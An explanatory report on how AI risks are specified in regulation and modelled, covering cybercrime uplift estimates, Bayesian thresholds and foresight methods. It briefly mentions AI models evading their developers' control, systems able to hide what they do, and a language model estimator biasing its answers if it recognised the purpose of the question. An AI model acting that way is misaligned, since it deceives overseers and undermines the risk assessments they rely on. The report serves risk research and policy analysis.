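The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

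- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by considering possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must write scenarios for each risk they identify and model it with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not specify those methods, and researchers have not agreed on them. Two developers could therefore both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

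California's SB 53 is narrower. It concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few routes:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight
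- a model that evades its developer's or user's control

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for such risks, but they have no general duty to search for other kinds of harm.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not list loss of control as a separate route. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

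The difference in scope matters for a harm such as nurses across a country losing their triage skills. A signatory of the EU Code might have to consider this harm if its model were the one hospitals relied on. California's law doesn't cover it, because it builds up over years rather than arising from a single incident.

### Capability is only part of a risk

OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels describe what a model can do. They leave out who wants to attack and how vulnerable the target is. A hospital's vulnerability, for example, depends partly on how often it updates its browsers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise many cyber thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of real attacks. They would prefer thresholds based on probability estimates.

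Models much weaker than those OpenAI rates Critical have also been used to cause serious harm. In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month, and demanded up to $500,000 for it. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. OpenAI designated its first Critical model only in September 2026, so anyone who took that threshold as the point where danger begins would have been misled.

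Developers still have good reason to measure capability. They can test a model before release and withhold it if necessary, but they have little influence over how quickly hospitals update their browsers. A dangerous capability may also be the earliest warning of a catastrophe that has no base rate.

Tests become less informative as models improve. A score of 100% on ExploitBench shows only that the next test must be harder. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz argues that models have reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company now relies on impressions. But Anthropic also reports that it has seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it can attribute to AI, and that its models are far from able to replace its researchers. These findings may be sound, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

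Testing dangers separately can also miss attacks that combine skills. Suppose a model is mediocre at hacking and moderately good at lying. It could phone a nurse, pose as technical support and get her password, after which it would need very little hacking. Yet its results on separate cyber and manipulation tests might not cause alarm. The frameworks do allow for some combinations. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level covers an entire attack, and one of Anthropic's threat models applies only to a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets and can hide what it does.

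### Enforcement, and harms without an owner

A developer may test for a danger outside its short list without attaching any consequence to the result. Anthropic checked how Opus 5.5 handled extended conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations. The model had improved on biological weapons but become worse on surveillance and influence operations, and Anthropic released it. No result on surveillance would have crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold like those for weapons. Slow societal harms are covered even less well. A test before release cannot detect them, and no single developer has to answer for them because they seldom have a single source.

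Adding such harms to the list would not necessarily help. A developer needs something it can measure and a point at which it must act, and nobody has proposed an obvious test for the future skills of nurses. When the danger is specific, a company can at least stop work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. The threshold was not the only reason, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face incident as well as to the early evidence about Astra.

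A threshold also binds a developer less firmly if the developer can rewrite it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. California's law helps somewhat, because a large developer risks a fine if it departs from its published framework, but it may still amend the framework if it publishes its reasons. Developers also usually decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold.

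### How a danger gets onto the list

Developers revise their lists, and manipulation is the clearest example. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, saying that the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The EU Code had specified the same risk two months earlier, which may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. The same capability could therefore delay a model at one company but not at another.

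Anthropic now has a threshold for harmful manipulation too, and its experience shows that much work remains after a danger is listed. It removed the safeguards from a version of Mythos 5.1 and measured how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range for the threshold's second tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the model was trying to influence simulated people.

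Incidents can also change how a company judges a danger already on its list. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests.

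## Modelling the path from AI capability to harm

A risk model sets out the steps between hazard and harm, with a number or a range of numbers for each. For example, a hospital may want to know how likely it is to lose its patient records in an AI-assisted attack, and what the loss would cost. It can't work this out from an AI model's score on a hacking test. Someone has to estimate how many criminals would use the AI model, how often they would attack, how many attacks would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

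One reason to build a risk model is to find out how much a safeguard helps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that developers who measure only capabilities cannot show how much their safeguards reduce the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

A risk model also shows where experts disagree. Two experts may both call a risk "significant" and mean different things. If one estimates that AI will double the number of attackers and the other expects no change, they know which figure to argue about, and later records may settle the argument. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses stay flat, reviewers can see that the prediction was wrong. Numbers also let a regulator set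 a direct limit on harm. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

### Fault trees and event trees

The 1975 reactor study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backward from an accident to its possible causes, while an event tree works forward from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. Both can describe the same incident, such as a hypothetical attack in which criminals lock a hospital's patient records for ransom.

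A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For the hospital to lose its records, an intruder must get in, the intruder's software must lock the records before anyone notices, and the backups must fail. An AND gate joins these three conditions because all of them are necessary. The intruder can get in through an unrepaired flaw in a browser or with a stolen password, and an OR gate joins these two routes because either is enough. Suppose the yearly chance of a break-in is 10% through the flaw and 20% with a stolen password. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.10 + 0.20 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.28. If the software goes unnoticed half the time and the backups fail a quarter of the time, the yearly chance of losing the records is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.035, or 3.5%.

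An event tree starts from the intruder's entry and works forward. In half the cases, staff notice the software and stop it. In another 37.5%, it locks the records but the backups work, so the hospital loses perhaps a day. In the remaining 12.5%, it locks the records and the backups fail. The event tree includes the less severe outcomes that the fault tree ignores, which is useful to a hospital that also wants to prepare for losing a day.

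The hospital can use either tree to compare safeguards before paying for one. An offline backup that fails 5% of the time would cut the yearly chance of losing the records from 3.5% to 0.7%. Repairing every browser flaw would cut it only to 2.5%, because attackers could still get in with stolen passwords.

### Listing hazards when there is no parts list

Because a general-purpose AI model has no list of parts that might fail, as a reactor does, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues work from a list of aspects of an AI system in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Jackson and colleagues describe the method in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The aspects fall into four groups:

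- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about medicine
- affordances, meaning the tools and access that people give it
- impact domains, the parts of society it could harm

The assessor goes through the aspects in turn and asks how each could produce a hazard, alone or together with others. Hazards can come from incompetence as well as competence, so a hospital's triage model is hazardous if it is bad at reading doses or very good at writing false but convincing notes. The assessor then traces pathways forward from aspects of the system and backward from harms. If the model has an affordance such as permission to edit patient records, the assessor might realise that an intruder could tell it to alter thousands of notes. Working backward from a harm, such as every hospital in a region turning patients away, might lead to a feature that nobody had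 thought dangerous, such as an automatic update that reaches all the hospitals on the same night.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a product of three probabilities, which Murray and colleagues reproduce:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the triage model can write convincing false notes, a 1% chance that someone uses it for this in a given year, and a 20% chance that a patient then comes to harm. Multiplying these gives 0.18%. The assessor would place the scenario in a broad band of odds rather than report that figure, then combine the band with a severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels. The bands span orders of magnitude, which avoids implying more precision than the evidence allows but makes them too coarse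 to show the effect of a modest safeguard. Murray and colleagues raise a different objection, that a systematic search of this kind can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the research organisation behind both papers by Murray and colleagues, takes the opposite course. It picks a few scenarios and estimates every step of each one. The method has six steps:

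1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack method. It favours attacks that have been common, and drops combinations that are unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI.
2. Build a model of each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. The team divides an attack into as many as 14 tactics, such as gaining entry or stealing data, which it takes from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. An attacker must succeed at every tactic in the model.
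3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. The figures come from police and government agencies, security companies and past cases.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on published tests, that can serve as evidence of how much an AI model would help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total.

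The four factors multiply:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The figures in this table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2.5m | 1.25 |
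| Expected annual harm | $10m | $36m | 3.6 |

The expected harm more than triples, even though no single factor doubles. Someone who tested only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would find a 1.5-fold increase and miss most of the rise in expected harm. The table can also be used to compare safeguards. Better defences that brought the probability of success back to 0.10 would alone reduce the expected harm to $24 million, while limits on automated use that brought attempts back to five a year would alone reduce it to $22.5 million.

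Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the factors using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The logarithm of 3.6 is the sum of the logarithms of the four ratios, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 3.6. In the example, attempts account for 37% of the increase, the probability of success for 32%, damage for 17% and the number of actors for 14%.

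### How small uncertainties become a large one

Nobody knows any of these factors exactly. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four figures with AI is correct to within a factor of two, so that the number of actors, for example, is probably between 6 and 24. If all four figures are double their true values, the expected harm is $2.25 million. If all four are half their true values, it is $576 million. Both extremes are unlikely when the errors are independent, because some errors will cancel others out. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is $9 million to $144 million, which is a factor of four in either direction from the central estimate.

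Most realistic models have no such shortcut, so analysts use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws one value at random from the range for each factor and multiplies them. One draw might be 9 actors, 11 attempts, a 0.2 probability of success and $1.5 million of damage, which makes $29.7 million. The computer repeats this many times, 100,000 in SaferAI's case, and the results form a distribution. An analyst can use it to find the chance that the harm exceeds any given amount. In the invented example, the average of the draws would be about $51 million, compared with $36 million from multiplying the central figures, because a few very costly draws raise the average.

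The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that errors are independent. An expert who overrates AI at one step will probably overrate it at the next, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling. SaferAI addresses this by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert, so that an optimist's figures stay together. But AI capabilities may also rise together, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Specifying all such links would take a lot of work, because Jackson and colleagues calculate that a risk model with five factors has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten factors has 45.

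### Nine models of cybercrime

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models built this way. They measure harm in dollars and leave out injury and psychological harm. The last column compares the expected harm without AI with that when attackers have full use of the best AI of October 2025.

| Attacker | Target and method | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small firms and regional banks; emails that redirect invoice payments | Higher |
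| One to three people | Data-rich organisations such as clinics; bought passwords, then extortion over stolen data | Higher |
| One to three people | Small and medium firms; emails that steal passwords for sale | Higher |
| Professional crime group | Banks, shops and telecoms firms; floods of traffic that shut down a service | Higher |
| Professional crime group | Small and medium firms; ransomware | Higher |
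| Professional crime group | Large companies; ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Regional electricity company; sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large electricity company; sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a major state | Weapons manufacturer; theft of designs with software that rewrites itself | Lower |

In its baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium firms, the team assumed 10 groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attempts a year and succeeding in 6.4% of them. A victim would spend about $650,000 on recovery. Roughly 30% of victims would also pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Together, these figures give a total loss of about $102 million a year. As a check, the team scaled up the ransom income of these hundred criminals to an estimated 3,000 people in the trade and got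 $600 million. An outside estimate of all ransoms paid in 2024 was $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible. But the inputs are less certain than this agreement suggests. One security company put the average ransom at about $550,000 in early 2025, while another put it at $2.73 million for 2024.

To estimate the uplift in this one scenario, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study. For each factor, the experts assumed that an AI model could solve a particular test task and every easier one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then met online to discuss their answers and afterwards estimated again.

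The tasks came from two published tests. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither test measures how well a model deceives people or negotiates a ransom, although both matter in a ransomware attack. The experts had to guess how skill at hacking tasks carries over to these other abilities, and several found this difficult. Some thought that a model strong enough for the hardest puzzles would also be more persuasive. Others replied that companies train newer models heavily on technical work, so skill at coding has become a weaker sign of skill at writing.

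The team also had to convert a model's score into a position on the list of tasks, and its rule for BountyBench was rough. The best model it knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This credited the model with easy tasks it had failed and ignored three hard ones it had solved.

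### What the nine models found

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for the lone amateur who sends fraudulent emails. It was higher still when the estimators assumed AI that could solve every task in the two tests. The chance that an attack succeeds rose in a different set of seven scenarios, which excluded extortion with bought passwords and espionage. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI, and there was no clear sign that it would lead ransomware groups to move from small firms to large ones.

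The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because the team had already excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The two decreases are no more reliable. They arose partly because the estimators thought that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of a flaw in the method. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of very costly outcomes. The estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the case with AI, which lowered the average even where they expected no real improvement for the victims. The same flaw may have reduced the apparent uplift in other scenarios.

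SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for these estimators in the other eight scenarios, because asking the nine experts about thousands of values would have taken too long. It instructed the model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. The team could compare human and simulated estimates only for ransomware against small and medium firms, where it had both.

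The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were sometimes as much as 70% lower. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. In the extreme case, an estimator who was 70% too low on actors, attempts and damage would arrive at a total 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of uplift in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low.

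The human estimates are not a proven standard either. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk when AI could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent because the instructions said that the AI could also solve all the easier ones.

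The experts' discussion may be more useful than their totals. When they considered the number of attackers, some argued that AI could not remove the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, because that barrier is trust. LockBit, one of the best-known groups, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could operate without a partner by adapting old, freely available ransomware code, though victims may not take an unknown group's threats seriously. Police could investigate this disagreement by looking for unaffiliated groups, a lead they would not get from a single verdict on whether ransomware risk is "high".

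The results also include a dollar range for the annual harm from ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. With the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates ran from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. The baseline multiplies single best guesses, while the $103 million comes from sampling whole ranges, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI made no difference.

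Murray and colleagues warn readers not to use the exact numbers for decisions, and say the results are illustrations, not forecasts. They think the models can still help rank risks or show the direction of a change. But because of the flaw behind the two decreases, even the ranking needs care. The figures for "current" AI also predate Astra by almost a year.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not respond to them. A developer with effective safeguards, or a hospital that uses AI to find its own security flaws, would therefore face a smaller risk than the models indicate. More fundamentally, the method measures uplift as a ratio to a baseline. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Estimating the risk of such an attack means choosing an absolute number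 without past cases as a guide. Whether to trust a probability chosen that way is a separate dispute. The authors say that an attack nobody has imagined requires a different approach.

### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks so that a regulator can tell when a risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI's nine models are simple Bayesian networks that follow an attack step by step. Jackson and colleagues want to include wider conditions too, such as how well the targets defend themselves.

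Three nodes are enough to show the principle. Suppose a regulator will restrict an AI model if it gives a typical hospital more than a 15% chance per year of a serious breach through fraudulent emails (the numbers are again invented). The first node is whether the model can write such emails as well as an expert. The second is whether the hospital's staff log in with security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. Arrows run from both to the third node, a serious breach.

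| Can the model write expert-level emails? | Do staff use security keys? | Yearly chance of a serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 30% |

Before anyone tests the model, the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it has the skill, and knows that 40% of hospitals use keys. Weighting the four rows by their likelihood gives a 13.4% chance of a breach, just under the threshold. Then a test shows that the model has the skill. The regulator discards the first two rows, and the chance of a breach becomes (0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 20%, which is over the threshold. If 80% of hospitals then adopt keys, the chance falls to 10% and the model is under the threshold again, although its capability has not changed.

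The network also works in reverse. If the regulator had no test result but learned that a hospital had suffered a breach of this kind, the probability that the model has the skill would rise from 50% to about 75%. Jackson and colleagues value this updating because the evidence on AI comes in pieces of different kinds, from laboratory tests to police reports, and a network can combine them. They point to maritime safety, where researchers have built networks from expert judgement because collisions are too rare to provide much data.

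They also argue that fault trees and Monte Carlo simulations suit AI less well than Bayesian networks, because fault trees are hard to revise as conditions change and Monte Carlo simulations typically need established historical data. The objection about data is weaker than it looks, since SaferAI ran its simulations on expert estimates, and a Bayesian network for AI would depend on much the same experts.

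Networks also have drawbacks. In the example, two yes-or-no nodes point to the third, so its table has four rows. If ten such nodes pointed to it, the table would have 1,024 rows, and someone would have to estimate each one. Arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, which makes it hard to represent hospitals adopting keys in response to breaches and criminals then changing tactics in response to the keys. The network also cannot show that 15% is the right limit. Jackson and colleagues regard setting the limit as a choice for society, and note that the people at risk from cyberattacks have little say in it.

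### Which method for which question

The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares the two proposals. Two of its three lead authors, Jackson and Murray, each led one of the proposals, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Jackson's Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm should we expect, and which step of an attack matters most? | Has the risk crossed a limit that requires action? |
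| What it represents | One kind of attack, step by step | Many conditions that influence one another, including defences |
| Typical result | A range of yearly damage | The probability of crossing the threshold |
| Main difficulty | Each scenario needs many estimates and covers only a small part of the risk | Tables grow quickly, and feedback is hard to include |

Jackson and colleagues think the choice of model depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital association with money for one defence needs to know which step of the attack to block, and SaferAI's kind of model suits that. A regulator deciding whether to stop a release needs a clear answer near the limit. The 22 workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Weather forecasters already average the results of different models. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage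 but both rank offline backups above staff training, which may be all the hospitals need to know.

The participants were less confident about how much of the total risk any set of risk models covers. Nobody can model every scenario, so adding up the risk from those that were modelled probably gives too low an estimate. Such an estimate can still help to rank safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe. There is also no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Adding more detail to each risk model would not solve this, and many participants doubted that the data could support it. A detailed risk model with poor data may look accurate even though its result depends mostly on a few guesses.

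It is also unclear how to validate these models, because the catastrophes of most interest have not happened. The paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. If a trial found that novices with AI completed a hacking exercise twice as often as novices without it, modellers could compare this with the experts' estimate for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the result. An analyst who found that the total hardly depended on the size of the ransom could focus on estimating the number of attackers instead. Such checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

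A language model used as an estimator belongs to the same class of system as the one being assessed, so both may share blind spots. A more capable model might also bias its answers if it recognised the purpose of the question. The paper does not reject the practice, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, but it calls for tests against known outcomes and for human oversight.

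Any risk model also needs updating. Participants generally favoured doing this when the evidence changes, for instance after a much stronger AI release or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates. Whoever updates the model needs a record of each assumption and its source to tell which assumptions a new event has overturned. The work also requires an organisation with enough money and access, and participants feared that too few people are doing it to keep up. They thought that developers might build the basic risk models and outsiders check them, but that the same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, because companies may otherwise keep quiet.

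The agenda covers only cyberattacks, some forms of loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues explicitly exclude questions specific to labour displacement and algorithmic bias, though they think some of their questions about method may apply there too. SaferAI likewise does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Part of the difficulty is that the formula depends on attackers and their attempts. If nurses across a country gradually lose the skill of triage, there are no attackers or yearly attempts to count, and no moment at which an attempt succeeds.

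## Searching for risks that are on no list

A risk model starts from a scenario that somebody has to think of first. An assessor who combines risk catalogues, incident databases and developers' tests will still miss a harm that nobody has written about, suffered or chosen to test for. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination", and Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applies the same lesson to today's technologies.

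Simply asking experts what else could go wrong may not help much. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people undervalue distant outcomes, misjudge feedback and neglect rare disasters. Foresight methods give people a procedure to counter these habits. Foresight differs from forecasting in that it explores the range of futures that could emerge without predicting which one will, according to researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

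Evidence about a new risk is weak because few people have studied it. But waiting for proof can make the risk harder to address, because people can change a technology most easily when it is young, which is also when they know least about its effects. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The immediate aim of foresight is to identify possible risks that someone can test, and how often it has been right is a separate question.

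### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of issues that few people have noticed yet. Conservation scientists have used it every year for more than a decade to look for new threats to wildlife. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe their procedure, which a hospital association could copy to look for new risks from AI in emergency care:

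1. The organisers settle the question, how many years ahead to look, who takes part and who will use the results. A scan by the US Forest Service began with "natural resources and the environment", which proved too broad, and narrowed it to forests.
2. About 25 people spend several months going through papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each anonymously submits two to five issues that are new, plausible and potentially important.
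3. Everyone scores all the issues anonymously. The organisers keep about twice as many as they finally want.
4. Each participant investigates about five issues that somebody else proposed, looking for evidence on both sides. These usually lie outside the participant's own field, because an outsider has fewer preconceptions.
5. The group meets and discusses every issue without knowing who submitted it. They also ask whether it is new or an old issue in new words.
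6. Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the top 15 go into the published list.

Because suggestions are anonymous, a junior nurse's gets the same hearing as a professor's. The cross-examination matters as much, since a striking idea may prove weak when two or three sceptical readers question it.

CSER's researchers often use a variant of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In a classic Delphi study, experts read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and those with extreme answers must justify them. The group usually moves towards agreement. In the IDEA protocol, which does not aim for agreement, participants argue openly about their differences, then each privately sends a final estimate to the facilitator, who combines the estimates.

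Suppose four experts estimate that a third of hospitals will use AI triage by 2030, and a fifth expert estimates 80%. In the discussion, she explains that her region has just signed a contract covering every hospital. Some of the others raise their estimates and some don't, and nobody has to admit a change of mind in public. CSER mostly limits such estimates to when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs research.

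Horizon scanning has influenced at least one prominent study of AI, a 2018 report on malicious uses that CSER helped to write. The report listed threats to digital, physical and political security. But there is still little experience of using horizon scanning on AI. The seven scans that CSER gives as examples all concern biology, public health or conservation.

One problem with the scoring is that an issue most participants find odd will score badly in both rounds, even if the one person who proposed it is right. CSER suggests secretly asking a few participants to play devil's advocate and criticise any emerging consensus. The organisers could also publish the low-scoring issues that had one passionate supporter.

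### The Futures Wheel, run by people and by AI agents

The Futures Wheel is a way to follow consequences further than people usually do. A group writes a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what would happen next. It writes the answers around the development as first-order consequences, then asks the same question about each of them. Three rounds are usually enough.

For example, the centre might read "every emergency department in the region uses AI triage". A first-order consequence is that new nurses rarely rank patients themselves. A second-order consequence is that, after some years, few nurses can do it without the model. A third-order consequence is that a hospital that finds a serious fault in the model can't switch it off, because nobody can take over. On another branch, patients learn which phrases get them seen sooner, so notes become less reliable and people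 who describe their symptoms plainly wait longer.

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this. They chose four uses of AI, ranging from common products to one that was only a concept, and rated the technological readiness of each on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Use | Readiness | A risk the agents found | A risk that human specialists added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot for lonely people | 9 | Professional expertise in mental health declines, leaving too little help in a crisis | None (the interviews covered the other three uses) |
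| Soft toy that answers children's science questions | 7 | Profiling begins in childhood and limits people's later opportunities | A child tells only the toy about abuse, and no school or police officer hears of it |
| "Griefbot" that imitates a dead relative | 5 | Disputes over the avatars overload the courts | Griefbots take over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities used to make |
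| App that would match people considering assisted dying with providers | 2 | Vulnerable people come under systematic pressure | A grey market in drugs develops |

Each wheel had six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agents worked separately through three rounds. In a pilot where the agents had no set attitudes to AI, more than 90% of the third-round results were risks rather than benefits, so the researchers gave each agent a different attitude, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Language models then removed the benefits and the duplicates. The researchers ran the process 30 times for each use. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, of which 27 remained as distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, of which 47 remained.

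For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each completed a wheel alone, some with optional help from AI. Separate panels of 170 and 120 experts then rated the risks from the agents and from the human participants without knowing the source. Seven senior specialists, whom the paper calls domain leaders, also rated the risks and gave interviews.

The agents found more risks than people working without AI help, and raters judged a far larger share of the agents' risks to be systemic. The expert panel put that share at 93% and the seven leaders put it at about 75%. For people without AI help, the share was mostly between 12% and 43%, although it reached 100% for the experts who considered the assisted-dying app. People with AI help listed more risks than those without it, but their systemic share was still lower than the agents'. The paper gives the lowest share for this group as 24% in one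 place and 43% in another. Raters considered the risks identified by people more likely and more severe than those identified by the agents.

The 93% figure calls for some caution because the agents' instructions defined a systemic consequence, and the agents wrote to fit that definition. One consequence they gave for a companion chatbot was "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce". That would be systemic, but it is harder to tell whether a chatbot would cause it. One leader doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

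The results on novelty are weaker still. Raters scored their agreement that a risk was novel from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agents' risks averaged 2.64 for the chatbot and 2.99 for the griefbot, both below the neutral midpoint of 3. Risks proposed by people scored lower, at 2.3 or below in most cases. Fröhling and colleagues accept that language models extrapolate from past text and rearrange risks people have already anticipated. A larger model may not solve this. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but like the other models it focused on social effects and almost never mentioned the environment. The human leaders had to point out that discarded toys would become electronic waste.

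The leaders added 19 risks, and the best came from picturing a particular person, such as a child with a secret. They said that starting from the agents' list was easier than starting from a blank page. This suggests dividing the work so that agents supply breadth, and people judge plausibility and add what they know from experience. But Fröhling and colleagues warn that AI suggestions may narrow people's own thinking, and one of their ideas for future work is to have human experts start and agents elaborate. A hospital, for example, could ask its nurses to list risks before showing them the agents' list.

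### Scenario exercises and pre-mortems

In a scenario exercise, people describe a whole future world and look for the risks in it, rather than working outward from one development as in the Futures Wheel. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this for *Risks on the horizon* (2024). Its researchers wrote several snapshots of greatly changed worlds, analysed the dangers in each, and traced the developments that might lead to each world. They identified 40 risks in ten clusters, then used a Delphi survey to rate their scope and severity. Respondents judged three to be potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and "loss of power by humans".

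The JRC looked at developments of every kind, whereas Kasirzadeh's 2025 "perfect storm" scenario concerns only AI. In it, manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each get slowly worse. None would destroy a society alone, but together they wear down its ability to recover until it collapses. The scenario illustrates how an assessor could rate all five risks as moderate and still miss the catastrophe. But scenarios can also mislead, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen in full.

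In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has already happened and ask how it came about. Each writes an account alone. The group then compares the accounts, looks for steps that recur and asks what would have stopped each one. People often find it easier to explain a failure they treat as fact than to predict one, and they can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

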